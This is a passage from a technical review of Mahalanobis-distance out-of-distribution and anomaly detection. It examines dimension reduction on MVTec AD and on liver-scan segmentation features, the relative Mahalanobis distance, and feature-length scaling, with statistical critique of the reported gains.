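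The low-variance and high-variance directions that the experiment compares also don't make up the full feature space. When there are fewer training images than features, the images don't vary at all in some directions. At level 7, the average category has at least 40 such directions. NPCA 0.01% kept only 15.6 components on average, so it must have left these directions out. The detector with all features does use them, because shrinkage gives them a small positive variance. The experiment therefore doesn't show what the zero-variance directions contribute.

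### What the smallest cuts lose

Rippel and colleagues write that "no considerable performance is lost" with only the trailing components, which is true of NPCA 1% but not of NPCA 0.01%. At level 7, performance fell by 0.6 percentage points with NPCA 1% and by 7.1 with NPCA 0.01%. The 0.01% cut also lowered performance by 9.8 points at level 5 and 6.8 at level 9. Yet the reduction they cite in favour of the method, from 272 features to about 16, comes from the 0.01% cut.

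Under the AUROC formula from the first section, a score of 0.967 with 272 dimensions corresponds to a squared shift of roughly 68, and a score of 0.896 with 16 dimensions to roughly 14. The 16 trailing directions would then hold a fifth of the squared shift in 6% of the dimensions. That is more per direction than average, but they would have to hold about a third for the reduction to improve the AUROC. Estimation errors probably lower the score more with 272 dimensions than with 16, in which case the true share is below a fifth.

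The summed score shows little of this loss. It falls only from 0.948 to 0.940 at the 0.01% cut, although no single level scores above 0.906 there. The levels evidently pick up different defects, so their sum can do better than any of them. NPCA also improves the weak early levels, which then add less noise to the sum. At level 1, the 0.01% cut raised AUROC from 0.603 to 0.699. Still, level 7 with all features scores 0.967, higher than every summed score in the table, so NPCA would not improve accuracy for someone who knew in advance which level to use.

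### Whether the gain is real

NPCA 1% raised the summed score by 0.8 percentage points. It is fairer to compare the two detectors within each category, because both were tested on the same categories. The standard errors of the two averages, 1.6 and 1.3 points, mostly reflect how much the categories differ in difficulty, so they make the gain look less certain than it is.

Rippel and colleagues report results by category for a later run, in which they enlarged the training sets with altered copies of the images. NPCA 1% raised the average AUROC from 0.952 to 0.958. Eight categories improved, four got worse and three stayed the same. Most of the gain came from the metal grid, which rose from 0.817 to 0.897; the average gain over the other 14 categories was only about 0.001. The grid's test set has 22 sound and 56 defective images, few enough for chance to shift an AUROC by several hundredths.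 The experiment is therefore good evidence that the trailing components can replace the full set, but only weak evidence that doing so improves detection.

Some of the gain may also come from shrinkage, which reduces the weight of the trailing directions more when the average variance is large. The leading directions raise that average when all features are kept. After NPCA removes them, the average covers only small variances, so the trailing directions keep more of their weight. A different covariance estimate might have had the same effect without dropping any directions.

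### Why narrow directions can be the most informative

The idea is older than deep networks. In *Feature Extraction for One-Class Classification*, Tax and Müller (2003) argued that the low-variance directions are the most informative when only one class has examples. In two-class problems, by contrast, engineers keep the high-variance directions in the hope that the classes differ there.

For example, suppose nothing is known about anomalies except that each feature lies between −10 and 10, with every value equally likely. In a direction where normal data have a standard deviation of 5, an interval that accepts 95% of normal inputs runs from −9.8 to 9.8 and also accepts 98% of anomalies. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.2 and accepts only 2% of anomalies. The direction with less variation therefore detects far more anomalies, and it can be found from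 normal data alone.

Keeping only the low-variance directions works if anomalies don't follow the pattern of normal variation. A deviation of a given size adds most to the Mahalanobis distance in the directions where normal data vary least. A scratch or a missing part may well produce deviations in those directions, since nothing in normal production resembles it. But some defects exaggerate an ordinary variation, such as when a dye whose shade always varies a little comes out much too dark. Those deviations lie along the high-variance directions, so a detector that uses only the low-variance ones may miss them entirely.

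Tax and Müller also described a limit, the trade-off between bias and variance. Dropping directions biases the detector, because more training data can't bring back a defect that showed only there. Keeping them makes the detector more variable, because it has to estimate more quantities from the same sample. According to Tax and Müller, this trade-off often makes it a mistake to retain the high-variance directions. The MVTec AD results suggest that keeping only the very narrowest directions is also a mistake. Tax and Duin (2001) had noted a related problem. With examples from only one class, the data support just one side of the boundary, so it is hard to decide how tightly the boundary should fit in each direction. A practical rule would have to choose which directions to keep without using the test defects, but a greedy search that adds components one at a time needs labelled defects.

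Rippel and colleagues also concluded that a network trained only on defect-free products is unlikely to learn the feature combinations that expose defects, because those combinations never vary among such products. A network trained on ImageNet, they argue, has already learned many of them from other images. To support this, they cite the weak results of networks trained from scratch, such as an autoencoder that learns to compress and reconstruct images of defect-free products, which reached 0.818. But the autoencoder differs from their method in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of the training data.

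Their test of a one-class support vector machine, an older method that draws a boundary around the normal data, is more informative because it used the same EfficientNet-B4 features. It reached 0.781, against 0.952 for the Mahalanobis distance, so pre-trained features were evidently not enough without a score that gives weight to the directions in which normal images barely vary. *SubspaceAD* (2026) applies a similar idea to small image patches. It uses PCA to describe normal variation and scores whatever falls outside the leading directions.

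### Good rankings with unreliable thresholds

AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks inputs, but a production line also needs a threshold. If a factory can tolerate false alarms on 0.3% of sound items, it would need several hundred held-out images to observe even one false alarm, and most MVTec AD categories have fewer than 300 training images.

Rippel and colleagues therefore tried to calculate the threshold by assuming Gaussian features and taking the value that 0.3% of the matching chi-squared distribution exceeds. They tested this mainly on level 7 of EfficientNet-B0, a smaller network. That level has 192 features, so the threshold on D² is about 251.

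The method failed on the original training sets, flagging 99.8% of normal test images as defective when it used all features. The bias in the covariance estimate explains this. With 192 features and 242 training images, the formula from the first section gives an average squared distance of 948 for a new normal image, almost four times the threshold. Shrinkage lowers this distance, but not by enough to prevent the false alarms.

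Next, they enlarged each training set by going through it 100 times and randomly altering the images in ways, such as rotation, that don't turn a sound item into a defective one. This made the threshold much more accurate, and the false alarm rate with all features fell from 99.8% to 13.5%. The ranking barely improved, with AUROC rising from 0.925 to 0.932. The table compares the cuts on the enlarged sets, all with a target false alarm rate of 0.3%.

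| Network and components | False alarms | Defects caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| B0, PCA 99% | 5.8% | 66.1% | 0.903 |
| B0, all | 13.5% | 80.2% | 0.932 |
| B0, NPCA 1% | 18.9% | 83.2% | 0.937 |
| B4, all | 44.7% | 95.9% | 0.971 |

The NPCA cut in this experiment is 0.01% in the paper's text but 1% in the heading of its results table. The high AUROC fits 1% better, given how much the 0.01% cut lost at level 7 of B4.

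Going down the table, the rankings improve but the thresholds get worse. In the B0 rows, the thresholds probably get worse because NPCA keeps the directions in which the training sample varies least, and part of that low variance is due to chance and won't recur in new images. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction and the sample has four times as many images as features. The smallest estimated variance would be about 0.25 and the largest about 2.25. A new normal image would then add an average of 4 to D² along the direction with the smallest estimate and only 0.44 along the one with the largest, while the chi-squared calculation assumes an average of 1 for both. NPCA keeps the inflated terms and PCA keeps the deflated ones. Adding altered copies of the training images reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because 100 versions of one bottle give little information about how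 bottles differ from each other.

All this can leave the ranking unchanged. If every variance were estimated at a quarter of its true value, the squared distances of sound and defective items would all be four times too large. Their order, and therefore AUROC, would stay the same, but the false alarm rate could approach 100%.

PCA's lower false alarm rate therefore doesn't show that it is a better detector. Rippel and colleagues also report results for stricter targets, which allow a comparison at similar actual false alarm rates. PCA 99% caught 66% of defects with 5.8% false alarms, while the detector caught 73% at 6.5% with all features and 74% at 6.8% with NPCA. A factory that can collect enough defect-free items to set the threshold directly should prefer the detector with the better ranking.

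The false alarms have another cause besides the covariance estimate. At a much looser target of 31.7%, PCA 99% produced 17.9% false alarms and the full feature set 30.4%, both below the target. Inflated distances alone would push the rates above every target. Either the distances of normal images have a longer tail than the Gaussian model allows, or a few categories have very high false alarm rates while the rest stay under the target. Adding training images alone would not fix a long tail. Rippel, Chavan and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Learning Gaussian Anomaly Detection by Fine-tuning Representations*, later proposed training the network further so that the features of normal images follow a Gaussian.

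### Dependence on controlled photographs

Normal images can barely vary in a direction either because the products are alike or because they were photographed in the same way. MVTec AD images show well-aligned items under controlled conditions. In a factory where the light or background changes, normal images would vary more in some of these directions, so the same defect would add less to the distance.

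*Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) replaced the backgrounds in MVTec AD with random textures and kept the products and defects. Popular detectors' performance fell by 1.7 to 16 percentage points, and in some cases their ranking changed. A newer dataset, MVTec AD 2, adds transparent, reflective and overlapping objects. *SuperAD* (2025) reports that mainstream methods score below 30% on the dataset's hardest scenarios, and that one detector's score for locating defects dropped by 51% under mixed lighting. These tests compared whole detectors, so it is still unknown how much of the loss came from the trailing directions.

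## CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10: the signal in leading directions, and repairs that keep every dimension

House numbers and product defects were easy to detect in directions where normal images barely vary. When the OOD images closely resemble the ID images, the leading directions can matter more. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren and colleagues used CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, as the ID data. Their OOD data were CIFAR-10, which has the same format and style but ten other classes.

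One study trained a Wide ResNet, an image classifier with 640 features before its class scores, and measured how much each principal direction of those features added to the Mahalanobis distance. In about the first 120 directions, the average contribution was clearly larger for CIFAR-10 images than for CIFAR-100 test images. In the other 520, the two averages were similar. The distance computed from all 640 directions had an AUROC of only 0.75.

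AUROC peaked at 0.797 when only the 76 leading directions were kept, and adding each further block of directions lowered it. Keeping only the trailing directions made detection worse than keeping all directions, whereas on house numbers the trailing directions had matched the full set.

### Why similar images differ in the leading directions

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same large collection of web images, so they have much the same resolution, colours and backgrounds, but they differ in what the pictures show. CIFAR-100 has no dog class, but a network trained on it has learned to recognise wolves and foxes. It represents a dog using the features it uses for those animals, as an unusual mixture of familiar traits. These traits vary a lot among the training images, so the dog's difference from those images falls in the leading directions. A picture of a house number contains patterns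 that none of the training images have, and these can shift its features along directions in which the training images hardly vary.

Ren and colleagues similarly conjecture that the first 120 directions hold features that distinguish classes, and the rest hold features that ID and OOD images share. The cutoff of 120 is roughly consistent with this, since 100 class means span at most 99 dimensions. But these principal directions describe variation within classes, so they aren't necessarily the ones that separate the classes.

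The uninformative directions also explain only part of the poor result. With 640 dimensions, an AUROC of 0.75 corresponds to a squared shift of about 35 in the formula from the first section. If the first 120 directions held all of that shift, dropping the others should raise AUROC to about 0.92, but no cut raised it above 0.80. Either the later directions also hold some signal, or the leading terms vary more than the formula assumes.

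### Subtracting the distance to a background

The remedy that Ren and colleagues propose, the relative Mahalanobis distance, doesn't require choosing a cut. It takes the class-conditional distance and subtracts the marginal one:

RMD(x) = D²(x) − D₀²(x), with D₀²(x) = (x − μ₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (x − μ₀).

Here D² is the distance to the closest class mean, and μ₀ and Σ₀ are the mean and covariance of all training vectors. A Gaussian's log-density is minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant, so RMD compares how well the closest class's Gaussian fits an input with how well a single Gaussian for all the training data fits it. An input that is equally unusual under both gets no extra score.

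To see what the subtraction does in each direction, choose coordinates in which the within-class variance is 1 everywhere and the overall mean is zero. Rotate them so that the class means vary independently along the axes, with variance bᵢ along axis i. None of this changes either distance. The total variance along axis i is now 1 + bᵢ, and the axis adds

(xᵢ − μⱼᵢ)² − xᵢ² / (1 + bᵢ)

to RMD, where μⱼᵢ is the coordinate of the closest class mean.

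Along axes where the class means coincide, the two distances have identical terms, as in the comparison on house numbers. These terms cancel for every input, so they add no random variation to the score. Where the class means differ, expanding the term gives z² the weight bᵢ/(1 + bᵢ), where z = xᵢ − μⱼᵢ is the deviation from the class mean. This weight is 0.09 for bᵢ = 0.1 and 0.9 for bᵢ = 9, so it falls gradually as a direction becomes less useful for telling classes apart.

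With c classes, at most c − 1 axes have a bᵢ above zero. RMD therefore uses at most 99 of the 640 directions when the ID data is CIFAR-100, and at most nine when it is CIFAR-10. The calculation includes all the features but projects them onto the directions that separate the classes.

Ren and colleagues illustrated the problem with a simulation in which two ID classes have means of −1 and +1 in the first of 1,024 dimensions, and the OOD data have means of −3 and +3. The standard deviation is 0.25 in every dimension, so each OOD mean lies 8 standard deviations from the closest class mean, a squared shift of 64. The AUROC formula predicts 0.834 for this shift, and the plain distance scored 0.831. RMD scored 1 because the contributions of the other 1,023 dimensions cancelled almost completely.

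On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, RMD scored 0.811, slightly more than the best cutoff Ren and colleagues found by trying every possible number of directions on the test data. The marginal distance alone scored 0.529, barely better than chance. Subtracting it from the class-conditional distance still helps because it removes variation that both distances share and that is unrelated to whether an image is OOD.

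The same cancellation removes any OOD signal outside the class-separating directions. For example, ResNet-101 has 2,048 features and ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so more than half of the network's directions cancel. In *Mahalanobis++*, replacing the plain distance with RMD lowered this network's FPR95 from 73% to 63% on near-OOD data, but raised it from 28% to 51% on far-OOD data. ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 showed the same pattern.

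### Gains on images, chatbot requests and bacterial DNA

Ren and colleagues tested RMD on the two CIFAR sets, CLINC (a collection of requests to a chatbot), and a genomics benchmark of DNA sequences 250 letters long. The genomics benchmark has ten classes of bacteria as ID data and 60 others as OOD data. The table shows some of the AUROC results. "Pre-trained" networks had learned from a large general dataset or, for genomics, from the benchmark's own DNA sequences without class labels. "Fine-tuned" networks were then trained further on the ID classes.

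| ID data (OOD data) | Network | Mahalanobis | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (CIFAR-10) | Wide ResNet, trained from scratch | 0.749 | 0.810 |
| CIFAR-100 (CIFAR-10) | Vision transformer, pre-trained | 0.672 | 0.799 |
| CIFAR-100 (CIFAR-10) | Vision transformer, fine-tuned | 0.944 | 0.931 |
| CIFAR-10 (CIFAR-100) | Wide ResNet, trained from scratch | 0.885 | 0.897 |
| CLINC (other requests) | BERT, pre-trained | 0.755 | 0.920 |
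| CLINC (other requests) | BERT, fine-tuned | 0.979 | 0.976 |
| Genomics (other bacteria) | Convolutional network, trained from scratch | 0.531 | 0.690 |
| Genomics (other bacteria) | BERT, fine-tuned | 0.559 | 0.720 |

The largest gain, 16.5 percentage points, came on CLINC with a language model that had not been trained on the task. The features of such a network describe many things that have nothing to do with the ID classes, and RMD uses the class labels to find the relevant directions. Fine-tuning trains the network to do much of this itself, and afterwards the plain distance did slightly better than RMD on CLINC and, with the vision transformer, on both CIFAR pairs. Janiak and colleagues found a similar pattern on ImageNet, where RMD lowered the average FPR95 of 15 of their 22 networks, with some of the largest gains in networks without ImageNet fine-tuning. For one such network, a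 version of the transformer EVA-02, FPR95 fell from 57% to 37%, but for another, DINOv2, it rose from 34% to 41%.

Fine-tuning did not fix the plain distance on genomics, where its performance depended strongly on when training stopped. With the convolutional network, its AUROC reached 0.662 after 50,000 training steps, then fell to 0.531 by step 500,000 even as the network's classification accuracy improved. RMD's AUROC rose and then stayed stable. With BERT, the plain distance peaked at 0.775 early in fine-tuning, above RMD's final 0.720. RMD's gains of about 16 points at the end of training are therefore partly due to a decline in the plain distance that earlier stopping could have avoided, although choosing when to stop would have required OOD examples.

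*A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (Linderman et al., 2025) compared the two distances on more datasets. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, RMD raised AUROC from 0.589 to 0.802 on near-OOD data and from 0.693 to 0.830 on far-OOD data. So RMD can help with far-OOD data too, despite the ResNet-101 result. But the classifier's highest class probability, a much simpler score, reached 0.803 on the same near-OOD data. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, RMD beat this baseline by only 0.9 points on CIFAR-100 with the Wide ResNet, and only matched it on genomics with fine-tuned BERT. On these datasets, the subtraction mostly brought the Mahalanobis distance from below the baseline to about the same level.

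### Feature vectors of uneven length

Like uninformative directions, the length of the feature vector adds noise to the distance. If features were Gaussian with the estimated means and covariance, lengths within a class would vary little, because a sum over a thousand squared coordinates is close to its average. In most of the ImageNet classifiers that Müller and Hein examined, lengths varied far more than that, both within and between classes.

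Suppose all coordinates of a vector are 10% larger than usual. In every direction where the class mean is zero, the squared coordinate grows by 21%. If the squared coordinates varied independently, their variation would partly average out, and a sum of 1,000 of them would have a relative spread of only 4.5%. A change in length doesn't average out because it affects all the terms at once. Dropping directions doesn't fix this, because the remaining terms still rise and fall together.

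Müller and Hein showed the effect with SwinV2-B, a vision transformer, and NINCO, a collection of images that contain no ImageNet objects. They multiplied the OOD feature vectors by a constant and left the ID vectors alone. Doubling the OOD vectors reduced FPR95 to zero. Halving them made the detector accept every OOD image, and it would also have accepted a vector of zeros. This is probably because the shared covariance averages over classes with long, widely spread vectors and classes with short, tightly packed ones. The result is too wide for the short, tightly packed classes, so the detector accepts anything near the origin.

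Their method, Mahalanobis++, divides each feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distances:

x → x / ‖x‖.

The classes then have more similar variances, and the features come closer to a Gaussian. With SwinV2-B, FPR95 on NINCO fell from 58% to 31%. Müller and Hein tested 44 ImageNet classifiers on five OOD collections. Detection improved for 41 of them, and the average FPR95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. The three exceptions were a ResNet-50 and two vision transformers trained with a recipe called augreg. The transformers' feature lengths already varied about as little as the Gaussian model predicts.

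Scaling also fixed failures on very simple far-OOD images, such as plain colours and noise. These images often produce short feature vectors, which the unscaled distance misclassifies as in-distribution. Müller and Hein ran 17 such tests and counted a test as failed if the detector accepted at least 10% of the images. The unscaled distance failed 5, 10 and 14 tests with three networks, and Mahalanobis++ failed none. On CIFAR-100, scaling lowered the average FPR95 of eight networks from 52.5% to 44.1%.

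Combining the two repairs brought no further gain on average. RMD on scaled features had an average FPR95 of 38.9% over the 44 ImageNet classifiers, better than RMD on raw features (41.8%) but worse than Mahalanobis++ alone. The gap to Mahalanobis++ was smallest on near-OOD data, where the combination had an FPR95 of 53.3% and Mahalanobis++ had 52.9%.

### What the shape of the variance spectrum predicts

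Since scaling to unit length helps most networks but harms a few, Janiak and colleagues made its strength adjustable:

x → x / ‖x‖^β.

Setting β = 0 leaves the vectors unchanged, β = 1 scales them all to length 1, and a negative β exaggerates their differences in length. Within the tested range of −2 to 2, the best value varied widely between networks and OOD collections. Choosing it by test performance would require OOD data, so the paper looked for properties of the ID features that go along with good detection.

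They settled on the product of two numbers. The first, the local intrinsic dimension, uses the distances from a point to its 50 nearest neighbours to estimate the number of independent ways inputs vary around it. The second is the steepness of the within-class variance spectrum, which they measured by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of each variance λᵢ against its rank i. A slope of −0.01, for example, would mean that the last of 768 variances is about 2,100 times smaller than the first, so the Mahalanobis distance gives the last direction about 2,100 times the weight of the first.

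Across networks, a lower product of spectral steepness and local dimension was associated with a lower FPR95 for all three distances (class-conditional, marginal and relative). A network can therefore detect well with a steep spectrum if its local dimension is low, or with a high local dimension if its spectrum is flat. Classification accuracy was a poor guide to detection performance, since networks could differ by more than ten percentage points in accuracy without differing in detection.

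To choose β for one network, Janiak and colleagues computed the product for each value of β and took the most pronounced peak or trough of the curve. For most networks this is a peak, even though lower products are better when comparing networks. They acknowledge that the pattern across networks need not hold within one. They link the curve to how much the scores of ID inputs vary, but their formula for this variation, fitted to each network, matched it only moderately, with a median rank correlation of 0.54.

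Choosing β gave only a small practical gain over unit length. Over 21 networks, FPR95 averaged 40.4% with raw features, 37.6% with unit length and 37.2% with the chosen β. The chosen β beat both fixed settings in ten networks, tied with the better one in four and did worse in seven. The spectrum's slope can thus help engineers judge whether a network suits Mahalanobis detection. They can't use it to decide which directions to drop, because tiny variances in the trailing directions don't determine whether an unfamiliar input will depart from the ID data in those directions.

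### A separate covariance for each class

Linderman and colleagues question whether classes should share one covariance. They model the ID data as a mixture of Gaussian classes that always leaves some probability for an unseen class. If all classes share one covariance, have many examples and lie far apart, the model's log-odds that an input belongs to a known class nearly match its RMD score. They then give each class its own covariance but pull the estimates towards a common one, with a strength learned from the ID data. This resembles shrinkage towards the pooled covariance instead of a multiple of the identity. On CIFAR-10, it raised near-OOD AUROC from RMD's 0.898 to 0.906. On ImageNet with 768 features, it lowered AUROC from 0.800 to 0.707, probably because 1,000 classes then need about 295 million covariance entries. Ignoring correlations and giving each class one scale factor worked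 better there, at 0.810, though it was worse than RMD on far-OOD data. When they varied the number of principal components before fitting, the model with full covariances stopped improving at 128, while the versions without correlations went on to do considerably better on near-OOD data.

### What dimension reduction can still add

RMD has much the same effect as dropping the right dimensions, and the comparison on CIFAR-100 suggests that it can work slightly better, without OOD data. But it can only find directions that separate the known classes. When there are more classes than features, as with ImageNet and a transformer with 768 features, the class means can differ along every axis, so no axis has to cancel completely in the relative distance. Some uninformative directions may then keep substantial weight. Applying PCA before computing the relative distance may therefore still help,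 and later experiments test this combination.

Scaling to unit length removes the variation that all directions share, but uninformative directions still contribute to the sum. It also can't make up for a lack of training data. With fewer training vectors than features, the detector still needs shrinkage, a pseudoinverse or fewer dimensions.

RMD doesn't work when there is only one normal class. The class mean and covariance then equal the overall mean and covariance, so the two distances are identical and RMD is zero for every input. A detector trained only on defect-free bottles or healthy organs therefore can't use RMD unless someone first divides the normal data into classes.

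## Liver scans: far more features than images

The shortage of training data is extreme in medical imaging, where a single three-dimensional scan can have far more features than a hospital has scans. Woodland, Patel and colleagues (2023) had 98,304 features per scan and 337 training scans in *Dimensionality Reduction for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Image Segmentation*. The Mahalanobis distance was useless on all the features, but reached an AUROC of 0.93 after PCA. Woodland, Patel and colleagues (2024) extended the experiment to three more networks and to KNN in *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

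### Poor outlines instead of unfamiliar sources

The networks outline the liver so that clinicians can plan radiotherapy. Clinicians check the outlines, but because most are good, clinicians may come to trust the networks too much. A detector could warn them when a network has probably failed on a scan.

Woodland and colleagues therefore defined OOD by the quality of the outline. They compared each outline with a reference using the Dice score, which is twice the volume the two share divided by the sum of their volumes. Scans that scored at least 95% counted as ID and the rest as OOD. If fewer than two scans reached 95%, they lowered the threshold to 80%.

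The labels would be very different if they were based on where the scans came from. The first network was trained on public collections, and all 27 of its test scans came from a cancer centre that supplied none of the training scans. The detector therefore has to find the failures among scans that all differ somewhat from the training data.

| Network and test set | Training scans | ID test scans | OOD test scans |
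|---|---|---|---|
| Swin UNETR, small MRI set | 337 | 13 | 14 |
| Swin UNETR, large MRI set | 371 | 345 | 7 |
| nnU-Net, large MRI set | 371 | 3 | 349 |
| nnU-Net, CT set | 2,840 | 226 | 22 |

Swin UNETR is based on a transformer and nnU-Net on convolutions. Both compress a scan step by step and then expand the result into an outline, and the detector uses the features from the most compressed stage. Both networks outlined the same 352 scans in the large MRI set, but only one of Swin UNETR's outlines scored above 95%, so its threshold was lowered to 80%. Swin UNETR's detector therefore had to find seven outlines that scored below 80%, while nnU-Net's had to separate three outlines that scored above 95% from the other 349.

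### Why every test scan was 1.5 billion away

With the first network, inverting the covariance matrix of the raw features took about 2.6 hours, and storing the inverse took 75.5 GB. The average distance was about 1,200 for training scans, 1.47 billion for test scans with good outlines, and 1.52 billion for test scans with poor outlines. The difference between the two test groups is only about 6% of the standard deviation within either group, which is consistent with the AUROC of 0.48.

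The estimation error described in the first section explains most of this. After their mean is subtracted, the 337 training vectors span at most 336 dimensions, so the estimated variance in the other 97,968 should be exactly zero and the covariance matrix should have no inverse. In practice, rounding errors can replace the zeros with tiny numbers, and the software then divides by them. If a variance is estimated as one billionth, a squared deviation of 1 adds a billion to the squared distance.

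Training scans do not deviate in the empty directions, so their distances stay moderate, but any new scan deviates there to some extent, whether or not the network outlines it well. Even the training distances seem affected by rounding, since an exact pseudoinverse would give every training scan a squared distance of 336.

PCA removes the directions in which the training scans don't vary, and this may account for much of the improvement. With 256 components, the detector keeps about three quarters of the 336 directions in which they do vary. Woodland and colleagues show that the raw distance fails, but not that PCA is the best fix, because they didn't test a pseudoinverse or shrinkage, either of which might have helped as much.

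### Four ways to shrink the features

Besides PCA, Woodland and colleagues tried three other reductions:

- Average pooling replaces each block of neighbouring positions in the feature map with its average.
- UMAP links each scan to its nearest neighbours and then arranges all the scans in a few dimensions so that linked scans stay close together.
- t-SNE converts the distances between scans into probabilities of being neighbours and looks for a low-dimensional map, here a flat one, with similar probabilities.

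The software package umap-learn can place new data in an existing UMAP map. Standard t-SNE cannot add data to an existing map, so a hospital using it would have to compute a new map whenever a scan arrived.

The table gives the best AUROC for each combination, with the number of PCA components in brackets.

| Detector | Small MRI, Swin UNETR | Large MRI, Swin UNETR | Large MRI, nnU-Net | CT, nnU-Net |
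|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, raw features | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Mahalanobis, PCA | 0.93 (256) | 0.85 (32) | 0.96 (8) | 0.56 (32) |
| Mahalanobis, pooling | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Mahalanobis, UMAP | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Mahalanobis, t-SNE | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| KNN, raw features | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| KNN, PCA | 0.90 (2) | 0.84 (32) | 0.97 (8) | 0.55 (8) |
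| KNN, pooling | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.54 |

("Raw" is not quite accurate for nnU-Net. It processes a scan in a varying number of overlapping windows, so Woodland and colleagues had to average over the windows first.)

With the Mahalanobis distance, PCA did better than pooling on all three MRI tests, probably because pooling doesn't remove enough dimensions. Swin UNETR's features form a grid of 8 × 4 × 4 positions with 768 numbers at each. The strongest pooling in the search reduces the grid to three positions, which leaves 2,304 features. That is nearly seven times the number of training scans in the small MRI experiment, so the covariance matrix still has no inverse and rounding errors can dominate the score.

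The two papers support this explanation. Both used the same first network and the same 27 test scans, but the score of the best pooling setting from 2023 fell from 0.76 to 0.54 in 2024, while another setting's score rose from 0.62 to 0.82. No PCA score changed by more than 0.03.

KNN needs no covariance, and on raw features it did far better than the Mahalanobis distance in all three MRI tests. It was also much faster, at about 0.02 seconds per MRI scan. But on CT it scored 0.52, which is no better than chance.

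### What the best of eight useless settings would score

Each reduced result in the table is the best of several settings, chosen by AUROC on the test scans, except the Mahalanobis results with t-SNE, which come from a single setting. For PCA, Woodland and colleagues tried 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 components. The best of eight scores tends to be too high, even if no setting is truly better than guessing, because some settings score well by chance.

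The standard-error formula from the first section estimates how much scores can vary by chance. With 14 OOD and 13 ID scans, a useless detector has a standard error of 0.11. It is also 0.11 for Swin UNETR on the large MRI set, where only seven of the 352 scans are OOD. For nnU-Net on the same set it is 0.17, because only three scans are ID, and on CT it is 0.065.

The best of eight independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. Eight useless, independent settings would therefore have an average best score of

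0.5 + 1.42 × 0.113 = 0.66

on the small MRI set. The same calculation gives 0.66 for Swin UNETR on the large set, 0.74 for nnU-Net and 0.59 on CT. The best PCA result on CT, 0.56, is below what luck alone would produce.

The eight PCA settings use the same test scans, though, and each one contains all the components of the smaller ones, so a chance advantage tends to raise several scores together. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the bonus from choosing the best is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.5, the expected best score on the small MRI set falls from 0.66 to 0.61. At ρ = 1, there is no bonus, because all the settings have the same score.

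KNN gives chance more opportunities, because Woodland and colleagues also tried eight values of K. PCA followed by KNN has 64 combinations, and the best of 64 useless, independent settings would average about 0.77 on the small MRI set. Correlation reduces this figure too, probably by a lot. (A later section deals with searches over hundreds of components, where the problem is much worse.)

Woodland and colleagues report a standard deviation for each AUROC, calculated by repeating the analysis five times with different random seeds. This doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of test scans. PCA involves very little randomness, so the deviation is often 0.00, and their t-tests can give p-values below 0.001 with only 27 scans.

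The scans aren't independent either. The 352 scans in the large MRI set come from 71 patients. In the small set, six of the 27 scans come from one patient, who was missing part of the liver because of a large tumour. Both distances gave these six clearly higher scores than the other scans, although the outlines varied widely in quality. The true standard errors are therefore probably larger than the formula gives.

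### Which gains survive

The table gives the Mahalanobis AUROC at all eight PCA sizes, since the full results are a better guide than the best score alone.

| Components | Small MRI, Swin UNETR | Large MRI, Swin UNETR | Large MRI, nnU-Net | CT, nnU-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.55 |
| 16 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.51 |
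| 32 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| 64 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| 128 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| 256 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| Average | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.53 |

On the small MRI set, the gain is too large and consistent to be an effect of choosing the size on the test scans. Even the worst size scored 0.70, higher than the best score expected from eight useless settings. Without choosing the size that way, the average of 0.84 is a more cautious estimate of the expected score than 0.93.

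A separate check also supports PCA on this network. Woodland and colleagues projected another 23 scans, which physicians had flagged for poor image quality, onto the first two components. Eighteen landed more than one standard deviation from the training mean, compared with 10 of the 14 poorly outlined scans and one of the 13 well outlined ones. The 23 scans had no reference outlines, so nobody knows how many the network outlined badly.

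With Swin UNETR on the large MRI set, every size from 8 up scored at least 0.75, so that gain probably holds too, despite the small number of failures. With nnU-Net, seven of the eight sizes beat the raw features, but the result depends on only three ID scans. If one of them resembled the poorly outlined scans, AUROC could drop by a third. The raw score of 0.69 is only about one standard error above chance, so the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

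The results don't support a PCA gain on CT. At all eight sizes, PCA scored between 0.45 and 0.56, within one standard error of 0.5. The evidence for UMAP is stronger. Across the eight sizes, it scored from 0.52 to 0.68 with the Mahalanobis distance and from 0.63 to 0.65 with KNN. The signal is probably real but of little practical use, because catching 90% of the poor outlines with the best UMAP setting would also flag 74% of the good ones. The CT network's Dice scores averaged 97% with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, so most of the outlines counted as failures probably scored just below the threshold and looked much like the successes.

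The best number of components ranged from 8 to 256, and a number chosen on one test did not always suit another. The 256 components that worked best on the small MRI set scored only 0.75 with Swin UNETR on the large one. Using 32 components every time would have scored 0.85, 0.85 and 0.89 on the three MRI tests, at most 0.08 below the best. Woodland and colleagues recommend choosing the method and its settings on a validation set of scans reserved for that purpose. These scans would need reference outlines and would have to include some failures.

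### Detecting the worst failures, not ranking all outlines

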